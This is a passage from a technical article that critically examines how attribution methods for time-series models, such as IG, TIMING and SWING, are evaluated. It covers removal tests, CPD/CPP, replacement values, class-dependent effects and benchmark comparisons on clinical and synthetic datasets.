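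A live monitor can save more computation by reusing the last explanation's scores for the move into the previous window. When a new hour arrives, only the move into the newest window needs new gradients. This takes one straight path per hour, the same number as IG. The old and new scores must be for the same class, but in a two-class model, switching class only reverses the scores' signs.

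## How to test an attribution on a time series

Nobody knows the correct attributions for a trained network on a real recording, so researchers test attribution methods indirectly. Some tests use synthetic data, in which known points determine the label, and check whether those points get the highest scores. Other tests replace the highest-ranked points in a series with some other value and measure how much the model's output changes. The CPD and CPP figures above for TIMING and SWING come from tests of this second kind.

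### Agreement with known important points

Many papers on time-series explanations use State, a synthetic dataset. In the version that Jang and colleagues describe, each series has three variables and 200 time steps. At every step the series is in one of two hidden states, which set the average level of each variable. The label at that step is 1 or 0 at random, with a probability that depends on the second variable in the first state and on the third variable in the second state. Exactly one variable's value is therefore important at each time step.

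The usual scores are the area under precision (AUP) and the area under recall (AUR). To compute them, one rescales the attributions to run from 0 to 1 and selects every point that scores at least some threshold $\tau$. Precision $P(\tau)$ is the share of selected points that are important. Recall $R(\tau)$ is the share of important points that the threshold selects. Both are then averages over all thresholds:

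$$\mathrm{AUP} = \int_0^1 P(\tau)\,d\tau, \qquad \mathrm{AUR} = \int_0^1 R(\tau)\,d\tau$$

An important point with a rescaled score of 0.2 counts as found at every threshold up to 0.2. AUR is therefore the average rescaled score of the important points, so it depends on the scores' spread as well as their order. Suppose the two important points score 1 and 0.2, and two unimportant points score 0.1 and 0. The ranking is perfect, but AUR is only 0.60. Taking the square root of every score doesn't change the ranking, but it raises AUR to 0.72 and lowers AUP from 0.97 to 0.89. A method that learns a mask with most values near 0 or 1 can reach a high AUR more easily than IG, even if both rank the points equally well.

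The area under the precision–recall curve (AUC-PR) plots precision against recall and uses only the ranking. A random ranking scores about as much as the share of points that are important, so Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?*, rescale it:

$$\text{AUC-PR}' = \frac{\text{AUC-PR} - \text{share of important points}}{1 - \text{share of important points}}$$

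After rescaling, a random ranking scores 0 and a perfect ranking scores 1. A raw score of 0.5 becomes 0.375 if a fifth of the points are important and 0.167 if two fifths are.

The important points are sometimes easy to guess without using the model. With the transition probabilities that Jang and colleagues give, the State dataset is in its second state, where the third variable matters, about 90% of the time. A rule that gives the third variable a score of 1 at every step and everything else 0 would therefore get about 0.9 on both AUP and AUR. DeepLIFT scored 0.926 on AUP and 0.359 on AUR on the same dataset.

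### Models that ignore the points that generated the label

Overlap with the known points is a fair test only if the model relies on them, and Jang and colleagues point out that nothing guarantees this. In the State dataset, even the best possible model would use other points too. The hidden state by itself helps predict the label, which is 1 about 80% of the time in the first state and 21% in the second. The model can't observe the state, so it has to infer it. The second variable averages 1.6 in the first state and −0.4 in the second, while the third averages 0.5 and −1.5, so both help identify the state. A good model would therefore use both variables at each step, and an attribution that correctly showed this would have lower precision.

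Baer and colleagues give a clearer case, using series of 150 steps of noise with one pattern added at a random place. The pattern is a level shift, a pulse, a sine wave or a rising trend, and the two classes differ in either its height or its length, which makes eight datasets. In one of them, the level shift lasts 30 steps in one class and 60 in the other. Both of their networks classified every test series correctly, yet IG's rescaled AUC-PR for the longer shifts was −0.10, slightly worse than random.

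Attributions for level shifts seem to concentrate on the points where the level changes. A network can measure how long a shift lasts from its two edges alone, so an attribution that highlights only the edges could describe the network correctly and still miss most of the 60 marked points. For the shorter shifts, the ordinary noise where a longer shift would have continued is also evidence of the shift's length, but the test marks that noise as unimportant.

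A simple way to check whether a model relies on the known important points is to replace only those points and see whether the output changes. If it hardly changes, the model doesn't rely on them, and the overlap between them and the attribution is not evidence about the attribution method. A large change shows that the model uses some of the points, though not necessarily all of them.

### Removing points together

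A removal test compares the model's behavior before and after points are removed, so it doesn't require knowing in advance which points are important. Some versions measure the fall in accuracy against the true labels. Jang and colleagues object that this shifts the focus from explaining the model to explaining the data. If the model relies on a misleading pattern, removing the pattern can improve its accuracy, and an attribution that correctly identified the pattern gets a bad score. Comparing the new output with the model's original output avoids this problem.

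Removing many points at once causes a different problem, because opposite effects cancel. Suppose the output is a constant plus the effects of four points, which are +0.3, −0.3, +0.1 and +0.1.

| Points removed | Change when removed together | Total change when removed one by one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The two largest effects | 0 | 0.6 |
| The two smallest effects | 0.2 | 0.2 |

When the points are removed together, a method that ranks the two weakest points highest scores better than one that ranks all the points correctly. Removing them one by one and adding up the sizes of the resulting changes puts the two methods in the right order.

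Cancellation can change how IG compares with other methods. Jang and colleagues compared the signed and absolute IG rankings described earlier with three other methods on the MIMIC-III death model. Extrmask and ContraLSP learn masks over the series, while TimeX++ trains a second network to produce explanations. The middle column gives the share of predictions that stay the same after the test removes the top 10% of points at once, so lower is better.

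| Method | Predictions retained | CPD |
| --- | --- | --- |
| IG, absolute ranking | 0.974 | 0.342 |
| IG, signed ranking | 0.855 | 0.248 |
| Extrmask | 0.930 | 0.204 |
| ContraLSP | 0.981 | 0.013 |
| TimeX++ | 0.991 | 0.027 |

When IG's attributions keep their signs, IG goes from behind Extrmask to well ahead of it on retained predictions, but its CPD falls. Jang and colleagues conclude that aligning the signs of attributions improves a method's score on tests that remove points together.

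The signed ranking isn't wrong. Its test removes the points that support the predicted class, and the result of 0.855 shows that the prediction does depend on them. A user who wants to know what supports a diagnosis may prefer this test. The comparison is unfair because one ranking contains supporting points and the other mixes supporting and opposing ones.

### CPD and CPP

Cumulative prediction difference applies the one-by-one count to the whole output of a classifier. Let $x_k^{\uparrow}$ be the series without its $k$ highest-ranked points, by absolute score. Then

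$$\mathrm{CPD}(x) = \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} \big\| F(x_k^{\uparrow}) - F(x_{k+1}^{\uparrow}) \big\|_1,$$

where $F$ here is the full list of class probabilities and $\|\cdot\|_1$ adds up the absolute changes in all of them. In a two-class model the two probabilities move by equal amounts in opposite directions, so CPD is twice the total movement of either one. This also applies to the figures given earlier for TIMING and SWING.

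Cumulative prediction preservation uses the lowest-ranked points instead:

$$\mathrm{CPP}(x) = \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} \big\| F(x_k^{\downarrow}) - F(x_{k+1}^{\downarrow}) \big\|_1,$$

where $x_k^{\downarrow}$ is the series without its $k$ lowest-ranked points. A high CPD means that the top-ranked points matter to the output. A low CPP means that the bottom-ranked ones don't. The second check is useful because a method can find a few strong points and still give low scores to others that matter. Jang and colleagues found this with Extrmask and ContraLSP, which tend to give zero to points that count against the prediction.

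CPD is never smaller than the change from removing the same points together, and the two are equal if every removal moves the output in the same direction. CPD prevents cancellation by removing points one at a time. If a program removes two at a time to save model runs, the +0.3 and −0.3 in the example cancel again.

### Replacement values

Removing a reading means replacing it with another number, and the resulting series may be out-of-distribution. For example, setting one reading in a steady stretch to zero creates the same kind of break as moving a single time step on an IG path. The change in output then reflects both the lost information and the model's behaviour on an unusual input.

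Kim and colleagues measured this in the Delta-XAI paper, using SWING's attributions on MIMIC-III. They replaced the removed readings with zeros, an average or forward-filled values. Their OOD score is the mean squared error of a generative model of the data, and CPD is again in thousandths.

| Measure | Zero | Average | Forward fill |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CPD | 28.12 | 14.85 | 12.98 |
| OOD score | 0.840 | 0.222 | 0.093 |

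Zero gives more than twice the CPD of forward fill and nine times its OOD score. Kim and colleagues conclude that zeros exaggerate the changes in output, and they use forward fill in their other tests. The conclusion is plausible, but forward fill also alters the series less. If a reading of 1.1 follows one of 1.0, zero moves it by 1.1 and forward fill by 0.1. A smaller change to the input would usually lower both measures even if neither series were strange. (The forward-fill figure of 12.98 is also well below the 23.87 that SWING gets in the paper's main comparison. The paper doesn't explain the gap, so these CPD values are best compared only with each other.)

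Forward fill can fail to remove a value that persists over several readings. Suppose lactate readings are 1, 5, 5, 5. Removing only the last one replaces it with another 5. Removing all three high readings gives 1, 1, 5, 5 if the program copies each value from the original series, but 1, 1, 1, 1 if it copies the last reading that remains. Only the second version removes the high lactate, so a paper that uses forward fill should state which version it uses.

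### Does zero replacement favour a zero baseline?

In a linear model, the value that the test substitutes for each reading determines which IG baseline is guaranteed the highest cumulative prediction difference (CPD). If the coefficients are $w_i$, IG with a zero baseline gives each reading a score of $w_i x_i$, and replacing that reading with zero changes the output by $|w_i x_i|$, so no other ranking can get a higher CPD. If the test instead replaces each reading with its average $m_i$, the change is $|w_i(x_i - m_i)|$, and no ranking can get a higher CPD than IG with an average baseline.

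For example, suppose both coefficients are 1, the readings are 5 and 2, and their averages are 5 and 0. IG with a zero baseline ranks the first reading higher. But replacing the first reading with its average doesn't change the output, while replacing the second with its average changes it by 2.

The results for trained networks support the same conclusion, but less strongly. Jang and colleagues removed 10% of the points and compared the two replacements. GradSHAP is a useful reference because it draws its baselines at random.

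| Method | MIMIC-III, zero | MIMIC-III, average | PAM, zero | PAM, average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TIMING | 0.597 | 0.250 | 0.602 | 0.463 |
| IG | 0.549 | 0.243 | 0.573 | 0.448 |
| GradSHAP | 0.522 | 0.250 | 0.518 | 0.421 |

On MIMIC-III, TIMING leads GradSHAP by 0.075 when the replacement values are zeros and ties with it when they are averages. The standard errors are about 0.04 for zeros and 0.015 for averages, so these gaps are uncertain. On PAM, which contains recordings from body-worn motion sensors, IG's lead over GradSHAP falls from 0.055 with zeros to 0.027 with averages. The zero baseline seems to account for some of that lead, but not all of it.

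Replacing values with the average is sometimes the same test as replacing them with zero. On two of the paper's other datasets, Wafer and Freezer, the two give identical results to three decimals, because series in the public archive that supplies both datasets come standardised to a mean of zero.

CPP has a similar problem when readings are exactly zero. Zero-baseline IG gives these readings no attribution, and replacing them with zero leaves the input unchanged. If a series contains 50 of them, IG's CPP over 50 points is zero for any model. Hospital data can contain many such readings if the pipeline fills gaps with zero.

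### Area, sliding-window and correlation measures

Kim and colleagues list three limits of CPD and CPP and propose a measure for each. The first limit is that the order within the top $K$ points hardly counts. In an additive model it doesn't count at all, since the same changes add up to the same total. Their area under prediction difference (AUPD) averages CPD over all shorter lists:

$$\mathrm{AUPD} = \frac{1}{2K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(\mathrm{CPD}_k + \mathrm{CPD}_{k-1}\big)$$

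Here $\mathrm{CPD}_k$ is CPD after $k$ removals. Three points from the earlier example have effects of 0.3, −0.3 and 0.1. Removing them from largest to smallest absolute effect gives running totals of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.7 and an AUPD of 0.42. Starting with the smallest gives 0.1, 0.4 and 0.7 and an AUPD of 0.28. The final CPD is 0.7 in either order. AUPP is calculated the same way from CPP.

CPD also treats each prediction separately, although a monitoring model's moving window includes the same reading many times. Kim and colleagues therefore average each reading's scores over nearby predictions before ranking:

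$$\bar\varphi_{t,d} = \frac{1}{2W-1}\sum_{T'=t-W+1}^{t+W-1} \varphi(x_{t,d} \mid T')$$

Here $W$ is the window length and $\varphi(x_{t,d} \mid T')$ is the reading's score for the prediction at time $T'$. Ranking points by this average and removing them as before gives the macro prediction difference (MPD) and the macro prediction preservation (MPP), which both have area versions. Almost half of the sum covers predictions from before the reading existed, where its score is zero, but this only rescales the result. The other half covers later predictions, so a live display couldn't use these averages.

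The averaging can greatly change a method's result. In the main MIMIC-III comparison, feature occlusion came 13th of 15 methods on CPP, at 44.02, but second on MPP, at 16.92. Its single scores appear to be noisy, and averaging appears to reduce the noise. But averaging also hides a reading that matters for only one prediction, which may be what a nurse wants to see.

The third limit is that CPD uses only the ranking of the scores. Their correlation measure correlates the $K$ highest and $K$ lowest scores with the size of the output change at each removal. Scores that match the effects of an additive model get a correlation of 1. The best method in the main comparison reached 0.40, and IG reached 0.17. Interactions make a perfect result unlikely, since earlier removals have already altered the series.

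### What else can raise CPD

Jang and colleagues warn that alternately removing supporting and opposing points can inflate CPD. This can't happen in an additive model, but it can when the output flattens near 0 and 1. Suppose a model's logit is 0, so its probability is 0.5, and the logit includes three effects of +2 and three of −2. The probabilities below are for one class.

- If one removes the three supporting points first, the logit falls to −6 and then returns to 0. The probability moves from 0.5 almost to 0 and back, for a total of about 1.0.
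- If one alternates, the logit goes from 0 to −2 and back three times. Each removal moves the probability by 0.38, for a total of about 2.3.

All six effects have the same size, so both orders are correct rankings by absolute score. Jang and colleagues say that methods should not use the signs to choose the order. The same mechanism may also explain part of the gap between IG's signed and absolute CPD, because a signed ranking keeps moving the output in one direction until it flattens.

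Small, meaningless changes in the output also add to CPD. If each of 50 removals shifted one class probability up or down by 0.002 at random, the output might end where it began, but the CPD of a two-class model would be 0.2. IG's CPD in the comparison above was 0.342. A method could therefore score higher by choosing points whose replacement disturbs the model's output, such as isolated readings in smooth stretches. Testing a random ranking on the same model shows how much of the total comes from these changes.

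### Different results for different classes

A replacement value can itself be evidence for a class. Suppose a network separates series that contain a wave from series that are flat around zero. Replacing points with zero makes any series look flatter. This will eventually change a "wave" prediction even if the attribution ranks the points poorly, but it may never change a "flat" prediction, even with the best ranking. A test score averaged over both classes then depends on how many series of each class the test set contains.

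Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025), in *Class-Dependent Perturbation Effects in Evaluating Time Series Attributions*, looked for this effect in four public datasets, with two networks and five attribution methods. They tested six ways of replacing values, including with zero, random noise, a local average or the same value with its sign flipped, and also tested a grid of constants from −2 to 2. The strategies that gave the strongest overall results often had the largest differences between classes.

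They measured quality with a degradation score. It compares the predicted probability when one removes the most relevant points first (MoRF) with the probability when one removes the least relevant first (LeRF):

$$\mathrm{DS} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\big(q_i^{\mathrm{LeRF}} - q_i^{\mathrm{MoRF}}\big)$$

Here $q_i$ is the class probability after $i$ of $m$ removals. Both orders use the same replacement strategy, so any disturbance that affects them equally cancels out. But if the prediction is "flat", meaning that no removal order can change it, the score is zero however good the attribution is.

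To expose uneven results, they subtract a penalty from the mean score. For two classes, the penalty is half the absolute difference between the class averages. At full strength, and with equally many series in each class, the adjusted score equals the lower class average. If one class averages 1 and the other 0, the score drops from 0.5 to 0. The adjustment is a useful warning, but it doesn't correct the test, since an attribution method may really be worse for one class. Reporting both class averages gives the reader more information.

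The two kinds of test can give conflicting results, as the synthetic study by Baer and colleagues shows. Overlap with the known pattern was better for the class with the stronger or longer pattern in seven of the eight datasets, while the degradation score was better for the other class in six. Correlations between the two measures within each class of each dataset ranged from −0.18 to 0.29. For IG on one network, with sine waves of different heights and points replaced with zeros, the degradation score was 0.78 for weak waves and close to zero for strong ones, but overlap was higher for the strong waves, at 0.26 compared with 0.17.

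Neither measure shows conclusively which class had the better explanations. Removal test results depend on what replaces the removed values, and the overlap test assumes that a good attribution covers the entire pattern, which Baer and colleagues acknowledge may be false. The study is also narrow, since it used series with one variable and one pattern each and tested three general-purpose attribution methods. But it shows that a good removal score is weak evidence that an attribution has located the pattern separating the classes.

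### Retraining, and testing the signs separately

In *TimeSliver*, Pandey, Mohapatra and colleagues (2026) avoid unfamiliar inputs by retraining the model. For increasing values of $u$, they keep the top-ranked $u$% of time points, set the rest to zero in both the training and the test series, train a new model and record its accuracy. They then take the area under the accuracy curve. Because each new model is trained on series with zeroed points, such points in the test series shouldn't disrupt its predictions.

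However, the new model isn't the one the user wanted to explain, and the mask can reveal the class. The original attributions depend on the class the first model predicted, so the positions of the retained points may reveal that class even if their values don't. The results give some reason to suspect this. On FordA, a machine-fault dataset, IG's two published areas imply an average accuracy of about 98.6% when the new models receive between 20% and 100% of the points. Networks that Baer and colleagues trained on complete FordA series reached 94% and 95%. The two papers split the data differently, so the comparison is only suggestive. On sleep recordings, accuracy fell sharply once the models received every point. Pandey and colleagues attribute that fall to points that count against the correct class, but it would also happen if the mask no longer revealed the class.

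Their other test checks the signs of attributions without retraining the model. It removes only the points with the most negative attributions, which should raise the logit of the predicted class. On the sleep recordings, removing IG's 2% most negative points raised the logit by 0.16 on average, while removing random points lowered it by 0.11. The results varied widely, with standard deviations of about 0.2. Because the removed points should all push the logit in the same direction, their effects are much less likely to cancel than when signs are mixed.

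### A test protocol

1. Fix the model, the class to explain and the test series before computing any attributions.

2. Run a synthetic dataset first, and check that replacing the known points changes the output. Report AUC-PR alongside AUP and AUR, and include a rule that ignores the model, such as always choosing the same variable.

3. Rank by absolute score for CPD and CPP. Break ties at random, because some methods give exactly zero to most of a series. Test supporting and opposing points separately if users will read the signs.

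4. Remove points one at a time and plot CPD and CPP against the number removed. A single value at $K = 50$ can hide a crossing between two methods, and 50 points are 3% of a 48-hour record with 32 variables but a third of a single-variable series of 150 steps.

5. Use at least three replacements, including one that none of the compared methods uses as its baseline. Report how unusual the altered series are next to each result. If two methods change places between replacements, report that as the finding.

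6. Add a random ranking and a ranking by distance from the replacement value, which needs no model. For a few series, also search for the point whose removal changes the output most, remove it, and repeat. This greedy search gives a high reference score for CPD, though not always the highest possible one. For 1,536 readings and 50 removals it takes about 75,000 model runs per series.

7. Report each class separately. Train the model several times, and compare methods by their differences on the same trained model.

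8. Choose the number of segments, the baseline and any other settings on one set of series and report results on another. An attribution method tuned on its own test set can raise CPD by exploiting any of the weaknesses above.

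## What the benchmarks show

In 2020, Ismail, Gunady and colleagues published *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions*, an early broad comparison of attribution methods on synthetic series. They found that the methods generally failed to identify which variables mattered at which times. Other researchers then developed methods specifically for time series, and two later papers compare many of these with variants of IG. Jang and colleagues tested TIMING against 13 other methods, and Kim and colleagues tested SWING against 14, including TIMING.

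These two comparisons are not independent of each other, because Delta-XAI's six authors include all three who wrote the TIMING paper. The same group therefore designed both methods and the main metrics, and ran the competing methods. A bias in the metrics could favour both TIMING and SWING.

### The competing methods

FIT scores a new reading by how much of the latest shift in the prediction it accounts for. Suppose a patient's predicted risk rises from 0.2 to 0.6 when new readings arrive. FIT keeps the new blood pressure, draws the other new readings from a generative model of the data, and runs the classifier again. If the risk is now 0.55, blood pressure alone accounts for most of the rise. FIT measures these gaps with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares two probability distributions. The final prediction diverges from the old one by 0.382 and from the one with only the new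 blood pressure by 0.005, so the score is the difference, 0.377.

WinIT extends this idea to delayed effects. It removes a variable's readings over a stretch of past time steps and measures how later predictions change.

Learned-mask methods give each value a weight $m_{t,d}$ between 0 and 1 and mix it with a replacement $r_{t,d}$:

$$\tilde x_{t,d} = m_{t,d}\,x_{t,d} + (1 - m_{t,d})\,r_{t,d}$$

An optimiser typically searches for weights that keep the output close to the original while retaining as few values as possible. The weights are the attributions, so they have no sign. Dynamask replaces the removed values with a blurred version of the series, while Extrmask learns the replacements together with the mask. ContraLSP trains them with contrastive learning and uses gates that push most weights to zero. TimeX and TimeX++ instead train a second network to imitate the classifier and produce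 the explanations.

Learning a mask can be slow. In Kim and colleagues' timings, Extrmask took 65 seconds per explanation and IG took 0.08.

### TIMING on six real datasets

Jang and colleagues used six real datasets and two synthetic ones, State and Switch-Feature.

| Dataset | What the model predicts | Series | Steps | Variables |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MIMIC-III | Death in hospital | 22,988 | 48 | 32 |
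| PAM | Which of eight activities a person is doing | 5,333 | 600 | 17 |
| Boiler | A valve fault in a simulated boiler | 90,115 | 36 | 20 |
| Epilepsy | A seizure in a one-second brain recording | 11,500 | 178 | 1 |
| Wafer | A fault in chip manufacturing | 7,164 | 152 | 1 |
| Freezer | Which of two freezers used the power | 3,000 | 301 | 1 |

The main classifier is a single-layer recurrent network with 200 units. The next table gives CPD after replacing the top 10% of values with zero, one by one. The "best learned" column shows the highest score among Extrmask, ContraLSP and TimeX++. The last column is TIMING's gain over IG divided by the combined standard error of the two scores.

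| Dataset | Best learned | IG | TIMING | Gain over IG | Gain in standard errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MIMIC-III | 0.305 | 0.549 ± 0.039 | 0.597 ± 0.037 | 8.7% | 0.9 |
| PAM | 0.380 | 0.573 ± 0.022 | 0.602 ± 0.033 | 5.1% | 0.7 |
| Boiler | 0.496 | 0.752 ± 0.013 | 1.578 ± 0.085 | 109.8% | 9.6 |
| Epilepsy | 0.032 | 0.054 ± 0.004 | 0.060 ± 0.005 | 11.1% | 0.9 |
| Wafer | 0.202 | 0.500 ± 0.017 | 0.674 ± 0.014 | 34.8% | 7.9 |
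| Freezer | 0.216 | 0.405 ± 0.111 | 0.409 ± 0.109 | 1.0% | 0.03 |

On this measure, plain IG scores 1.5 to 2.5 times as high as the best learned method on every dataset. TIMING scores higher than IG on all six datasets, but the gain is clearly larger than the noise only on Boiler and Wafer. The last column treats the two scores as independent, but both methods probably explained the same trained networks, so the column may understate how steady the gains are.

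We can learn little about any of the methods from the Epilepsy result, because a CPD of 0.060 in a two-class model means that the predicted probability moved by a total of only 0.03.

On Boiler, replacing values with averages reduces TIMING's gain to 66%, which is still large. But the paper gives segment settings only for MIMIC-III, and those allow segments of up to 48 steps, longer than Boiler's 36-step series. Without the settings for Boiler and Wafer, where TIMING succeeds most clearly, readers can't tell how much of each series it kept intact.

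Jang and colleagues also tested a transformer and a convolutional network on MIMIC-III, removing 50 values. On the transformer, CPD was 0.103 for IG and 0.109 for TIMING, with standard errors of 0.005. On the convolutional network, it was 0.925 for IG and 1.173 for TIMING, a difference of about two combined standard errors. Extrmask scored about half as high as IG on both networks.

### Where learned masks do better

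Learned masks perform best on older tests that remove many values at once. These results come from the recurrent network on MIMIC-III. The first two columns show results for removing the top 20% of values together, and the last two show results for removing values one by one.

| Method | Predictions retained (lower is better) | Fall in class probability (higher is better) | CPD, 50 values | CPD, 100 values |
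| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Extrmask | 0.932 | 0.234 | 0.204 | 0.281 |
| ContraLSP | 0.921 | 0.127 | 0.013 | 0.028 |
| Dynamask | 0.974 | 0.016 | 0.052 | 0.079 |
| IG | 0.974 | 0.001 | 0.342 | 0.469 |
| TIMING | 0.975 | 0.004 | 0.366 | 0.505 |

Extrmask's fall of 0.234 is a real effect, since the values it selects support the prediction. But the first two columns use IG's absolute ranking, and IG's signed ranking beat Extrmask in the earlier comparison, so these columns don't show that learned masks find supporting values better than IG does.

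ContraLSP has the lowest CPD in the table but changes more predictions than any other method, possibly because its mask separates useful values from useless ones without ranking the useful ones. Its CPD roughly doubles when the number of removed values doubles, as one would expect from an unranked list. IG's CPD rises by only 37%, because its first 50 values matter more than the next 50. ContraLSP could therefore be reasonable for choosing a large set of values but poor for finding the top few.

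Learned masks also recover the marked points best on Switch-Feature. Each of its 1,000 series has three variables, 100 steps and three hidden states. The state determines which variable sets the label probability, and it stays the same from one step to the next 95% of the time.

| Method | AUP | AUR | CPD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Extrmask | 0.978 | 0.745 | 0.174 |
| ContraLSP | 0.970 | 0.851 | 0.158 |
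| TIMING | 0.926 | 0.434 | 0.208 |
| IG | 0.918 | 0.433 | 0.196 |
| Dynamask | 0.362 | 0.754 | 0.069 |

The difference in AUR partly reflects how close the scores are to 0 or 1, as explained earlier. The task is also easy to solve without a model. In every state, the marked variable has the average furthest from zero, at 0.8, −1.0 or 0.8. At the dataset's noise level, choosing the variable with the largest absolute value would identify the marked one at more than 80% of steps.

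The success of learned masks doesn't extend to State, where Extrmask's AUP falls to 0.557 and its AUR to 0.012. No method exceeds LIME's CPD of 0.163 on State, so TIMING has no clear lead there either.

### SWING on hourly predictions

For their main comparison, Kim and colleagues used the MIMIC-III network described earlier and explained the change between consecutive hours for 6,221 patients, with five predictions per patient. They removed 50 values and replaced them using forward fill. MPD and MPP are the sliding-window versions of CPD and CPP. All scores are multiplied by 1,000, and the standard errors are below 0.2.

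| Method | CPD (higher is better) | CPP (lower is better) | MPD (higher is better) | MPP (lower is better) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IG | 13.42 | 33.55 | 16.14 | 29.46 |
| TIMING | 14.99 | 31.22 | 16.50 | 27.19 |
| Extrmask | 16.66 | 29.91 | 17.51 | 29.64 |
| TimeX | 16.99 | 50.34 | 19.45 | 51.06 |
| FIT | 3.40 | 35.52 | 7.11 | 12.07 |
| WinIT | 19.64 | 29.22 | 24.87 | 26.11 |
| SWING | 23.87 | 17.76 | 22.27 | 18.20 |

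SWING leads clearly on CPD and CPP. WinIT has a higher MPD than SWING, perhaps because WinIT scores a reading by its effect on several later predictions. FIT has the lowest MPP but also the lowest MPD, so removing either its top-ranked or its bottom-ranked values has little effect.

IG comes eighth of 15 on CPD, behind WinIT, TimeX and Extrmask, so these results do not show that IG generally beats newer methods.

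Puzzlingly, for every method in the table except SWING, removing the 50 lowest-ranked values changes the output more than removing the 50 highest-ranked ones. A random ranking would make the two totals equal on average, so by this comparison 14 of the 15 methods do worse than random. Kim and colleagues report no random ranking to check this against.

Forward fill may explain part of IG's weaker result. Suppose a normalised reading falls from 2 to 0. IG with a zero baseline gives the new reading a score of zero, but forward fill replaces it with 2, which may change the output a lot. A reading that stays at 2 can get a high score, but forward fill leaves it unchanged. SWING fits the test much better because its main term multiplies a gradient by the step from the previous reading to the current one, and forward fill reverses that step. SWING's lead may therefore partly reflect the match between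 its baseline and the replacement value.

#### Large changes in risk

Doctors mostly need explanations when the risk changes noticeably, but such changes are rare in this test. Kim and colleagues report separate results for changes in predicted probability of at least 0.1 and for smaller ones. IG's CPD is 281.32 for large changes and 11.44 for small ones. The overall figure of 13.42 implies that large changes make up only about 0.7% of the cases, and SWING's figures imply the same share.

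SWING also leads on the large changes, with a CPD of 397.28, compared with 341.14 for WinIT and 285.87 for TIMING. Its advantage over IG is 41% on these changes, compared with 78% over all cases. The correlation between its scores and the output changes is 0.57, compared with 0.37 for IG. WinIT again has a higher MPD than SWING, at 408.03 compared with 388.43.

#### Other networks, gaps and datasets

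Each cell in the next table gives CPD, then CPP, both again multiplied by 1,000. The first four rows use MIMIC-III. The gap is one time step unless the table gives another.

| Test | IG | TIMING | WinIT | SWING |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Convolutional network | 28.7 / 41.4 | 29.8 / 40.5 | 23.2 / 55.6 | 44.0 / 24.5 |
| Transformer | 16.3 / 33.5 | 22.5 / 31.5 | 17.2 / 34.4 | 25.5 / 17.6 |
| Gap of 6 hours | 44.2 / 91.7 | 52.8 / 87.9 | 53.0 / 91.2 | 51.5 / 61.9 |
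| Gap of 24 hours | 45.8 / 103.5 | 58.8 / 97.9 | not tested | 41.1 / 60.3 |
| PhysioNet 2019 | 2.7 / 3.2 | 2.7 / 3.1 | 1.9 / 3.9 | 3.1 / 2.3 |
| Activity | 19.8 / 17.5 | 13.8 / 19.4 | 6.6 / 24.1 | 21.8 / 7.6 |
| Delayed Spike | 290.7 / 13.1 | 327.3 / 261.3 | 426.7 / 398.1 | 318.0 / 3.4 |
| Switch-Feature | 464.2 / 11.0 | 418.7 / 14.0 | 507.9 / 12.5 | 536.4 / 7.3 |

PhysioNet 2019 is a sepsis-prediction task with hospital data. Activity contains movement recordings from five people. In the synthetic Delayed Spike data, the label changes two steps after a spike in the first variable.

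SWING has the lowest CPP in every row, but its CPD lead disappears at longer gaps. At 6 hours, TIMING and WinIT are slightly ahead. At 24 hours, SWING also trails plain IG, and TIMING's CPD is 43% higher than SWING's. Someone explaining changes over a day therefore has to choose between TIMING, which is better at finding the readings that most affect the prediction, and SWING, which is better at finding those that can be ignored.

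Some of SWING's leads are also too small, given the standard errors, to show that it is better. On Activity, SWING scored 21.8 on CPD with a standard error of 0.8, and DeepLIFT scored 21.0 with a standard error of 0.6. On PhysioNet 2019, TIMING has a higher MPD than SWING, at 3.02 compared with 2.81.

The Delayed Spike row shows why CPD alone can mislead. WinIT has the highest CPD, but the values it ranks low matter almost as much as those it ranks high. Its average CPD over all shorter lists is only 114.5, which is what a single decisive value ranked about 37th in a list of 50 would produce. The equivalent rank is about 10th for SWING and 8th for IG. A window has only 120 values, so a list of 50 can include the spike even when the method ranks it low.

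TIMING beats or matches IG on both hospital datasets, whose windows have at least 1,536 values. It does worse than IG on both measures on Activity and Switch-Feature, whose windows have 600 and 150 values. In Delayed Spike, its CPP is about 20 times IG's. A likely cause is that the default 50 segments cover nearly all of a small window, as described earlier, but this is a guess because Kim and colleagues don't report the segment settings they used for TIMING on these datasets. Jang and colleagues report large gains for TIMING on Boiler and Wafer, so it can do well on small inputs, perhaps with other settings.

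### Why the two papers' numbers can't be compared

IG's CPD on MIMIC-III is 0.342 in the TIMING paper and 0.013 in Delta-XAI once one undoes the scaling by 1,000. This doesn't mean that IG got worse. The two papers measure different things:

| | TIMING paper | Delta-XAI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Output explained | One prediction | Change between two predictions |
| Task | Death in hospital | Death within 24 hours |
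| Network | GRU, a recurrent network | LSTM, another recurrent network |
| Replacement in the main test | Zero | Forward fill |

A change between consecutive hours is usually tiny, which lowers CPD, and so does forward fill.

Comparing each method with IG within the same paper removes the difference in scale, but the rankings still disagree:

| Method | CPD relative to IG, TIMING paper | CPD relative to IG, Delta-XAI |
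| --- | --- | --- |
| TIMING | 107% | 112% |
| Extrmask | 60% | 124% |
| TimeX | 19% | 127% |
| WinIT | 6% | 146% |
| Feature occlusion | 5% | 98% |
| ContraLSP | 4% | 96% |

Of the results here, only TIMING's small advantage over IG stays about the same between the two papers. WinIT goes from one of the worst methods to well ahead of IG in Delta-XAI. It was designed for models that predict repeatedly, so Delta-XAI's task may suit it better. But the replacement also changed, and the two papers don't separate these effects.

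Feature occlusion scores surprisingly low in the TIMING paper, at 5% of IG's score. The method replaces one value at a time with zero or random noise and scores that value by the change in output. If it used zero, it should do well in a test that sets values to zero one by one. The low score suggests that it used noise or that its implementation differs from the test in some other way.

### Tests by other groups

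Lan and colleagues compared their random-order method with TIMING and other methods on video. They used two networks that locate actions in video, TriDet and ActionFormer. Both networks take a sequence of feature vectors for short clips as input. The data came from THUMOS14, a set of YouTube videos, and EPIC-KITCHENS-100, a set of unedited kitchen recordings. For each combination of network and dataset, they explained between 198 and 273 correct detections.

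The removal test replaces a stretch of the video with real features from another video without the action. It measures how well the summed attributions in each stretch correlate with the resulting change in output. The restoration test starts from replaced content and puts the original stretch back.

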